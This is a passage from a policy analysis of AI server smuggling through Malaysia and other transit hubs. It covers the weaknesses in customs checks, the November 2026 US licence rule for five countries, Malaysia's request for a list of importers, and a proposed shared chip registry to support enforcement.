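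The permit rule also applies in free zones, but customs gets less information about goods in transit. A company that brings servers into Malaysia proper files an import declaration, whereas goods that only change planes appear mainly in the airline's cargo list and in transshipment papers. Customs also collects no duty on these goods, so it has less reason to question their value or tariff code.

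Time between flights is also short, although officials have not said how long the October servers had been in the warehouse. Officers inspected the warehouse at 11:30, when it was 23:30 the previous evening in Washington. If they had asked BIS whether the servers had an American licence, they would have had to wait until its office opened at 21:00 Malaysian time. They could seize the servers without an answer because the label was false. If a shipment is labelled honestly, officers might have to decide whether to hold it before BIS replies.

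### Forwarders, owners and late statistics

Freight forwarders often combine goods from several senders into one consignment to get a better price from the airline. The airline then issues a master air waybill that names the forwarder as sender and the forwarder's agent as recipient. The forwarder issues separate house air waybills that name the real seller and buyer. An officer who sees only the master air waybill may find the goods described only as "consolidated cargo".

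The chain can include several forwarders. In August 2025, according to The Straits Times, the United States charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a company in El Monte, California, to China through forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors counted more than 20 shipments and said the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the forwarders that received the goods. Malaysian customs would have seen a delivery to a local forwarder but could not have seen who was paying without the Californian company's bank records.

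Each additional company makes it harder to check a shipment in time. Suppose that five companies each hold one part of the record, and each has an 80% chance of answering a question from customs within a day. The chance that all five answer is:

0.80^5 ≈ 33%

If the servers have also changed owner twice on the way, one of the five may honestly not know who owns them now.

Trade statistics come too late to fill the gap. Malaysia publishes each month's figures around the 20th of the next month, so a server exported on 15 October would appear about five weeks later, as part of a national total. A server in transit would not appear at all, because the UN's guidelines for trade statistics exclude goods that merely pass through a country. Transshipment might therefore explain part of the difference that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records. Such comparisons can show officials which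 route deserves attention, but only after the servers have left.

### Malaysia and three other hubs

Kuala Lumpur is a small hub by regional standards. The table compares Malaysia with Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The cargo figures are approximate, cover the main airport in each place and date from around 2024.

| Hub | Air cargo a year | Law on goods in transit | Position on US controls |
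|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.7 million tonnes | Permit rule written for advanced AI chips, including in free zones | Does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls |
| Singapore | 2.0 million tonnes | Permits for listed strategic goods, with a shorter list for transit | Does not enforce them, but prosecutes false declarations |
| Hong Kong | 4.9 million tonnes | Licences for listed strategic goods, with a shorter list for transit | Does not enforce them |
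| United Arab Emirates | 2.2 million tonnes | Permits for listed strategic goods, including in free zones | Promised in 2025 to align its rules more closely with American ones |

On paper, Malaysia has the most specific transit rule for AI chips. Singapore and Hong Kong take their control lists mainly from international agreements, while the AI chip limits are an American measure that Malaysia copied. Yet MITI repeated in November 2026 that Malaysia does not enforce controls other countries impose unilaterally. That position is hard to reconcile with the trade agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025.

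Singapore's fraud case has gone further in court than the Malaysian airport cases, which have not led to a public trial so far. Police and customs in Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

Cooperation between Singapore and the United States has been uneven. US agencies say American agents and Singaporean officials jointly checked Megaspeed in June 2025 (The Business Times, *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, 2026). Singapore's complaint that Washington gave it little help can still be true, because a joint visit does not oblige either side to hand over its files. Senior officials discussed the case in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking (Garekar,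 *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). By 24 November, the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms (Wong, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

Hong Kong is the largest of the four and the least likely to help. Its government says it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions, and in 2020 it suspended its criminal legal assistance agreement with the United States. Since that year BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter needs the same licence for both. Hong Kong customs does look for false labels when enforcing Hong Kong's own laws. Lo's *Hong Kong customs seizes HK$50 million of smuggled Malaysia-bound computer goods* describes two containers that were supposed to hold metal materials and cables. They were the ninth and tenth such cases in five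 months if customs counted each shipment separately. But those goods were going to Malaysia, so the case offers little reason to expect Hong Kong to stop AI servers bound for the mainland.

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates have needed an American licence for advanced chips since October 2023, three years before buyers in Malaysia did. When the United States agreed to large chip sales in May 2025, the Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion. Their record is mixed, because after 2022 American and European officials repeatedly pressed them to stop traders from reexporting sensitive electronics to Russia. A licence lets BIS examine the buyer in advance, but it does not help with servers that someone else bought and is only moving through Dubai.

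### Whether smugglers move to another hub

Stricter checks at one hub give smugglers a reason to use another. Suppose that a shipment is worth $12.2 million and the chance of losing it in Kuala Lumpur rises from 2% to 10%. The expected loss rises as follows:

before: 0.02 × $12.2 million = $244,000

after: 0.10 × $12.2 million = $1.22 million

The smuggler would save money by switching to any route where the risk is still 2% and the extra cost is under $976,000. Freight for five tonnes costs a small fraction of that. The incentive disappears if all the hubs raise the risk together.

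This calculation leaves out the difficulty of building a new route. A smuggling network needs a forwarder that asks few questions, a company to receive the goods and people it trusts. Replacing them takes time, and newcomers are more likely to make mistakes or talk to the police. Stricter checks may therefore reduce smuggling even if some of it moves to other routes.

There is little direct evidence of such a shift in AI servers. The Straits Times carried a report that Taiwan suspects smugglers of taking Nvidia chips to China through Japan, but that route may have been in use before it attracted attention. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, so smugglers were using several countries before Malaysia's permit rule could have made them change routes.

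The airport cases suggest the opposite. If customs is right that one network was behind both seizures, the network lost 72 servers in June and used the same free zone again in October. It may have considered the June seizure bad luck and still thought the risk was low. It may also have had no other route ready.

Trade with Russia offers stronger evidence that goods can move between hubs. After Western countries banned many direct exports in 2022, their sales to Kyrgyzstan and other neighbours of Russia rose sharply, and sensitive electronics reached Russia through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. But many of those goods were cheap, common parts that thousands of traders could supply. AI servers come from a few builders, so a surge in orders from a new country is easier to notice.

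Researchers could test the idea by comparing server imports and exports in several countries before and after July 2025. They would need to distinguish smuggling from data centre growth, which is difficult with existing customs codes. Counting seizures would not be enough, since a country that searches harder will find more even if the number of smuggled servers stays the same.

### Trackers, cargo data and cooperation

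No single measure would remove all these obstacles. The table compares shipment trackers, advance cargo data (details that an airline sends to customs before it loads the goods), and cooperation between governments.

| Obstacle | Shipment tracker | Advance cargo data | Cooperation between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much cargo to inspect | Points to one package | Lets officers choose before landing | Adds tips and lists of suspects |
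| Codes that do not identify AI servers | Avoids the problem if linked to a serial number | Helps if it includes the model | Needed for a common code |
| Short stops | Gives the position, but not the next flight | Can show the onward booking | Needed once the plane has left |
| Repacking in a free zone | Works only until someone unpacks the server | Little help | Little help unless the host inspects |
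| Several forwarders and owners | Shows the route, but not the owner | Helps if it includes house air waybills | Needed to inspect companies' records abroad |
| Late trade statistics | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem | Needed to compare records quickly |
| Moves to another hub | Shows the new route | Works only where customs requires it | Needed to tighten several hubs together |

A tracker could have helped customs identify the cargo seized in October. If the tracker's number had been on a list of AI servers, customs could have seen that a box labelled "electronic components" held a tracker registered to a server. This works only if the tracker is still in the box and the seller has given the list to someone who shares it with Malaysia. The tracker's location would not have revealed a problem if the seller had declared a stop in Malaysia.

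Advance cargo data would do the most to give officers more time. The United States has required it for incoming air cargo since 2018. Before loading, the airline or forwarder reports the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, the number of packages, their weight, a description and the air waybill number. With the same details and the booking for the next flight, officers in Kuala Lumpur could begin checking a pallet from Taiwan almost five hours before it landed. They could compare the weight with the description and look up the recipient. The data alone would not expose a consistent lie, because it would contain the same false information as the warehouse label.

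Customs can expose such a lie only by comparing the label with records from the country where the servers were sold, and Malaysia cannot order companies there to provide them. Customs also needs the United States to answer questions about licences within hours. The shared technical limits make those questions easier to ask, but Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed, although both had been investigating the company for well over a year.

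Cooperation between countries matters most after a shipment has taken off. If the October servers had left on schedule, Malaysia could only have asked the next country to hold them, and that country might not have considered the shipment illegal.

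## November and December 2026: US licences for five countries and Malaysia's request for importers' names

On 19 November 2026, five weeks after the seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport, BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement lets officials examine the buyer before a server leaves the factory, whereas a customs search can catch a diverted server only once it is in transit. Malaysia said it could not help enforce the rule without knowing who the buyers were.

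### Which sales need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced AI chips and servers to or within the five countries, which the bureau says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

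A buyer needs no licence if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and someone files certain reports. European and Japanese companies do not get this exclusion. The table shows how the rule applies to some typical cases.

| Transaction | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A builder in Taiwan sells servers to a Malaysian cloud company in Johor | Yes |
| The same builder sells them to an American cloud company in Johor | No, if the reports are filed |
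| A German company orders servers for its data centre in Johor | Yes |
| A reseller in Singapore sends servers from its stock to Thailand | Yes |
| A Malaysian company sells installed servers to another Malaysian company | Yes, even if they stay in the same rack |
| A Malaysian company moves its own servers from Johor to Kuala Lumpur | Probably not, because neither user nor use changes |

The last case matters for tracking because most servers in Malaysia arrived before the rule and have no licence, so their owners can move them around the country without telling the US government. If servers do have a licence, it may name the building where they should be, and BIS can make that location a condition.

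The rule took effect on the day it was published. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, so until 19 December a customs officer who finds an unlicensed server cannot assume the shipment is illegal. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

### Reports from sellers and location data

According to its summary, the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A company can do this without knowing where the chips are, and the summary does not mention trackers, location verification or any other location data.

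According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor submits the reports on sales to American companies. The summary describes them only as "certain reporting requirements". A seller would normally know the declared delivery address, but to confirm later that the chips are there, it would need the buyer's cooperation or a chip that supports location checks.

BIS could demand more as a licence condition, but not from American buyers, who have no licence. Most of them are probably low-risk, but an American address alone is weak assurance. The company at the centre of the August 2025 smuggling charges was in El Monte, California.

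The other main part of the rule covers chips that stay where they are but serve Chinese customers over the internet, which tracking hardware cannot detect. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole in the controls on physical sales. A supplier now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million across all the chips involved. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers,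 would reach it. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

### The threat to countries that tolerate evasion

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements for chips, lowering their status in the US export control system, and blacklisting or temporarily cutting off the foreign companies and people involved.

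Import restrictions could hurt Malaysia most. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

The summary does not explain how the department would decide that a country tolerates evasion. A government that ignores smuggling clearly tolerates it, but it is harder to judge one that tries to stop smuggling and fails. Malaysia could cite the 102 servers its customs officers seized in June and October. An American official could reply that Malaysia still says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Without a published standard, Malaysia has good reason to favour visible measures such as seizures and instructions to data centres, whether or not they are the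 best way to find missing servers.

### What governments have said about Megaspeed

The inquiry into Megaspeed shows how little governments can find out about shipments after delivery. Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 and has complained of limited help from the United States.

Malaysia's position changed several times in November 2026. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said that Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix was not under investigation, but on 13 November his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that the ministry was trying to establish whether chips brought into Malaysia, "if any", had been reexported lawfully, which left open whether any had arrived.

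On 18 November, Johari said he was asking Washington to clarify the new restrictions. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify the country's 117 approved data centre projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements. The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

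The US then blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates over suspected diversion to China. The News International says three of the seven are registered in Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. It is probably wrong about the last, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

Malaysia has told data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them. The News International describes this both as a request and as an order. An order would make it easier for an operator that breaks a lease to show a court that it had no choice. Either way, Malaysia is asking companies on its territory to follow an American blacklist, despite its policy on unilateral controls.

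The instruction could also make the servers harder to find. If a landlord ends a blacklisted company's lease, someone has to move its servers while the government is still trying to work out what entered the country. It would be safer to leave the servers in their racks, record the serial numbers and forbid anyone to remove them until the inquiry ends. This would also suit landlords if the ban is short. Ismail (2026), in *Larangan AS berhubung tujuh syarikat dipercayai sementara*, reported on 30 November that the ban was believed to be temporary.

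### The request of 1 December

On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said Malaysia had proposed that Washington "give us a list". CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he explained that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. About 20 months earlier, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment.

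Johari has a point, because Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres declare their users. But his complaint is somewhat overstated, because every importer files a customs declaration with its name, a customs code, the quantity and the value. Customs could search the declarations filed under the code for computers for machines worth more than, say, $100,000 each, far more than an ordinary web server. This would give the ministry a first list of importers within days, though it would miss any who lied about the goods.

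An American list would have gaps too, because most earlier buyers never applied for a US licence and export filings don't cover servers flown directly from Taiwan. Nvidia and the server builders know more, and BIS can demand the records they must keep for five years under US rules. But those records would often name a distributor in Singapore instead of the final customer.

The importer may not be the company that ends up with the servers. Suppose a distributor sells 24 servers to a company in Johor and 16 to another in Kuala Lumpur, and a logistics firm imports all 40 in one shipment and delivers them. A list of importers would include only the logistics firm, and officials would need its delivery records to find the two companies that have the servers. Malaysia should therefore also ask for the declared end users and the quantities, so that inspectors know where to go and how many servers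 they should find there.

### Who holds the records

The missing information mostly exists, but in separate files.

| Holder | What its records show | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip serial numbers and direct customers | Buyers further down the chain |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, and who ordered it | Later resales |
| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer | What that buyer does with the server |
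| BIS | Licence applications, sellers' reports and US export filings | Older sales shipped from outside the United States |
| Malaysian customs | Importer, customs code, quantity and value | Chip model and serial numbers |
| MITI | Export and transit permits, approved data centre projects | Imports and sales within Malaysia |
| Data centre | Tenants, racks and deliveries | Earlier owners of a tenant's servers |

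Even someone with all seven sets of records would struggle to join them, because they describe the servers differently. The builder lists a serial number, customs records list a code and a value, and the data centre may use its own inventory number. Where the serial number is missing, an analyst has to match records by date, quantity and company name. This becomes guesswork once a distributor has split a shipment or a company has changed its name.

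US law is also a barrier, because it keeps export licence applications and export filings confidential. The Commerce Secretary can release them if this is in the national interest, so Washington could give Malaysia at least some of what it asked for without a new law. But it might hesitate because a leaked list could warn a company under investigation, and because American suppliers would not want competitors to learn who their customers are.

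The new rule will slowly improve the American records, because licence applications name the buyer and the end user, and sellers will report on the American customers who are exempt. But this information will cover only new transactions. The chips Malaysia has been asked about arrived years ago, and someone would have to count them in the data centres.

### What a shared chip registry would record

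The News International reports that Malaysia wants to use the list to track shipments in a public registry. A chip registry like the one the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed in 2024 could supply much of the missing information, but the United States and Malaysia have not agreed on a design. To help stop diversion, the registry would need roughly the following entries.

| Entry | Who makes it | When | Who can see it |
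|---|---|---|---|
| Chip serial number and public key | Chip maker | At manufacture | BIS, host government, inspectors |
| Server serial number and the chips inside | Server builder or repairer | At assembly and after repairs | BIS, host government, inspectors |
| Owner, user and ultimate parent company | Seller, confirmed by buyer | At each sale or lease of a server | BIS, host government |
| Authorised building | Owner, confirmed by data centre | Before delivery and before each move | BIS, host government, inspectors |
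| US licence or exclusion | BIS | Before shipment | Customs along the route |
| Dispatch and arrival | Forwarder and data centre | The same day | Customs along the route |
| Date and result of the last check | Inspector or location software | After each check | BIS, host government |

The public key would let an inspector use attestation to confirm that the chip in the server is the one in the registry. The registry should not include the names of people who rent computing power over the internet, because the renters can change every hour and the new rule already requires the cloud company to investigate its large customers.

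The most important feature is that two parties confirm each handover. Suppose a builder in Taiwan dispatches 30 servers to Johor on Monday and enters Wednesday as the arrival date. The registry marks them as in transit. When they arrive, the data centre scans the serial numbers, and the registry changes their status to installed or stored. If the registry has received no scan by Wednesday night, it alerts Malaysian customs and BIS. A smuggler would have to either let the alert go out or find someone at the data centre willing to make a false entry in their own name.

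The IAEA uses a similar method for nuclear material. Countries report what they ship and receive, and the agency matches the shipper's report with the receiver's. These reports are generally due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the material moved. That would be far too slow for servers, which can leave Malaysia on the next flight. A chip registry would need entries within hours, preferably made by scanning labels.

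Mistakes would be manageable. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers, and each server needs two new entries a year because of repairs, moves or sales. If 1% of those 25,000 entries were wrong, officials would have 250 discrepancies to resolve a year, or about five a week. Electricity use offers a rough check on the larger totals. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about ten kilowatts, so 1,000 busy servers can draw about ten megawatts. An operator who claimed to have that many in a building using only two megawatts would have to explain the difference.

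A fully public registry would be a bad idea because it would help thieves and reveal trade secrets. A public list of companies approved to hold AI servers would be more useful because sellers and landlords could check a new customer against it. BIS already publishes the names of its validated end users.

Customs officers would need very little of the confidential information. An officer in Kuala Lumpur could scan a server's serial number and learn that its authorised location is Johor and that nobody has approved its export. The officer would not have to see the price or wait for an office in Washington to open. If the label on the box is false, someone still has to decide to open it, but the officer could then use the registry to identify the contents quickly. Once registration was a condition of import, an unregistered server would also be suspicious.

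Control of the registry would probably cause the most disagreement, for the same reasons that a live feed of location data would. As a compromise, each government could keep the records for servers on its own territory and share only records of handovers, licence details and unexplained alerts. Singapore would have to take part for this to work well, because many servers bound for Malaysia pass through companies there.

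Both governments would also need legal authority. The Chip Security Act would give it to the US government if it became law. Malaysia's proposed data centre law would be an obvious place to require serial-number inventories, reports of removals and access for inspectors. The permit rule does not cover servers that stay in Malaysia. A new law could also cover servers already installed, which the American licence requirement mostly does not apply to.

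### Costs to Malaysia's data centres

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in Malaysia's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion and reports analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. By 9 December the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time for any slowdown to show up in investment figures.

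Delay is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose that a Malaysian cloud company orders 100 servers with 800 chips, expects to rent each chip for $2 an hour, and has customers 70% of the time. Every day without the servers costs it:

800 × $2 × 24 × 0.70 = $26,880

If the licence takes 90 days, the company loses about $2.4 million in revenue, or 6% of the servers' cost at the October price. Saving some electricity and keeping its money for longer would reduce that loss, but the company might also lose customers who could not wait. These figures are invented. A refusal would cost far more than a delay, because the company might already have paid for a building and a power connection.

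An American competitor next door could get the same servers without a licence, so the rule may reduce total investment less than it reduces the share held by Malaysian, European and Japanese companies. Malaysia would still get the construction work and electricity sales, but foreign companies that answer to the US government would own more of its data centres.

Anwar said on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in the country. The rule does not forbid Chinese investment, but a data centre built mainly to serve large Chinese customers now needs a US licence for its chips and may not get one.

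### Arguments over the rule

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar says that China had exploited gaps in the controls for years and that the rule will help protect America's lead in AI. His statement is mainly about remote access, but the Megaspeed case is a good argument for the licences too. Suppliers kept shipping to Megaspeed without a licence after its ownership changed in 2023. Under the new rule, BIS would have had to approve those sales, so government officials, and not just companies that stood to earn billions from them, would have examined the change of ownership.

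The Super Micro case shows the limits of this argument, because a licence officer would have read the same allegedly false records. An application would have let BIS ask questions, and lying in it would have been a further offence, but only a check after delivery could have shown that the servers were gone. BIS already has too few staff for such checks, and it must now process applications from five more countries.

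Critics have also questioned how the rule was made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has to run the rule but may have had little say in whether it could do so, though this does not make the rule wrong. Morrison Foerster adds that some of the changes were unexpected and that the rule makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals. Companies could comment only after the rule had taken effect. BIS would probably answer that advance notice would have given buyers time to stock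 up.

Applying the rule to five countries has a clear advantage over pressuring Malaysia alone, because a smuggler cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering through Singapore or Thailand instead. But Japan, another suspected smuggling route, is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add a country, though officials would first have to notice that it was importing more AI servers than its data centres could use.
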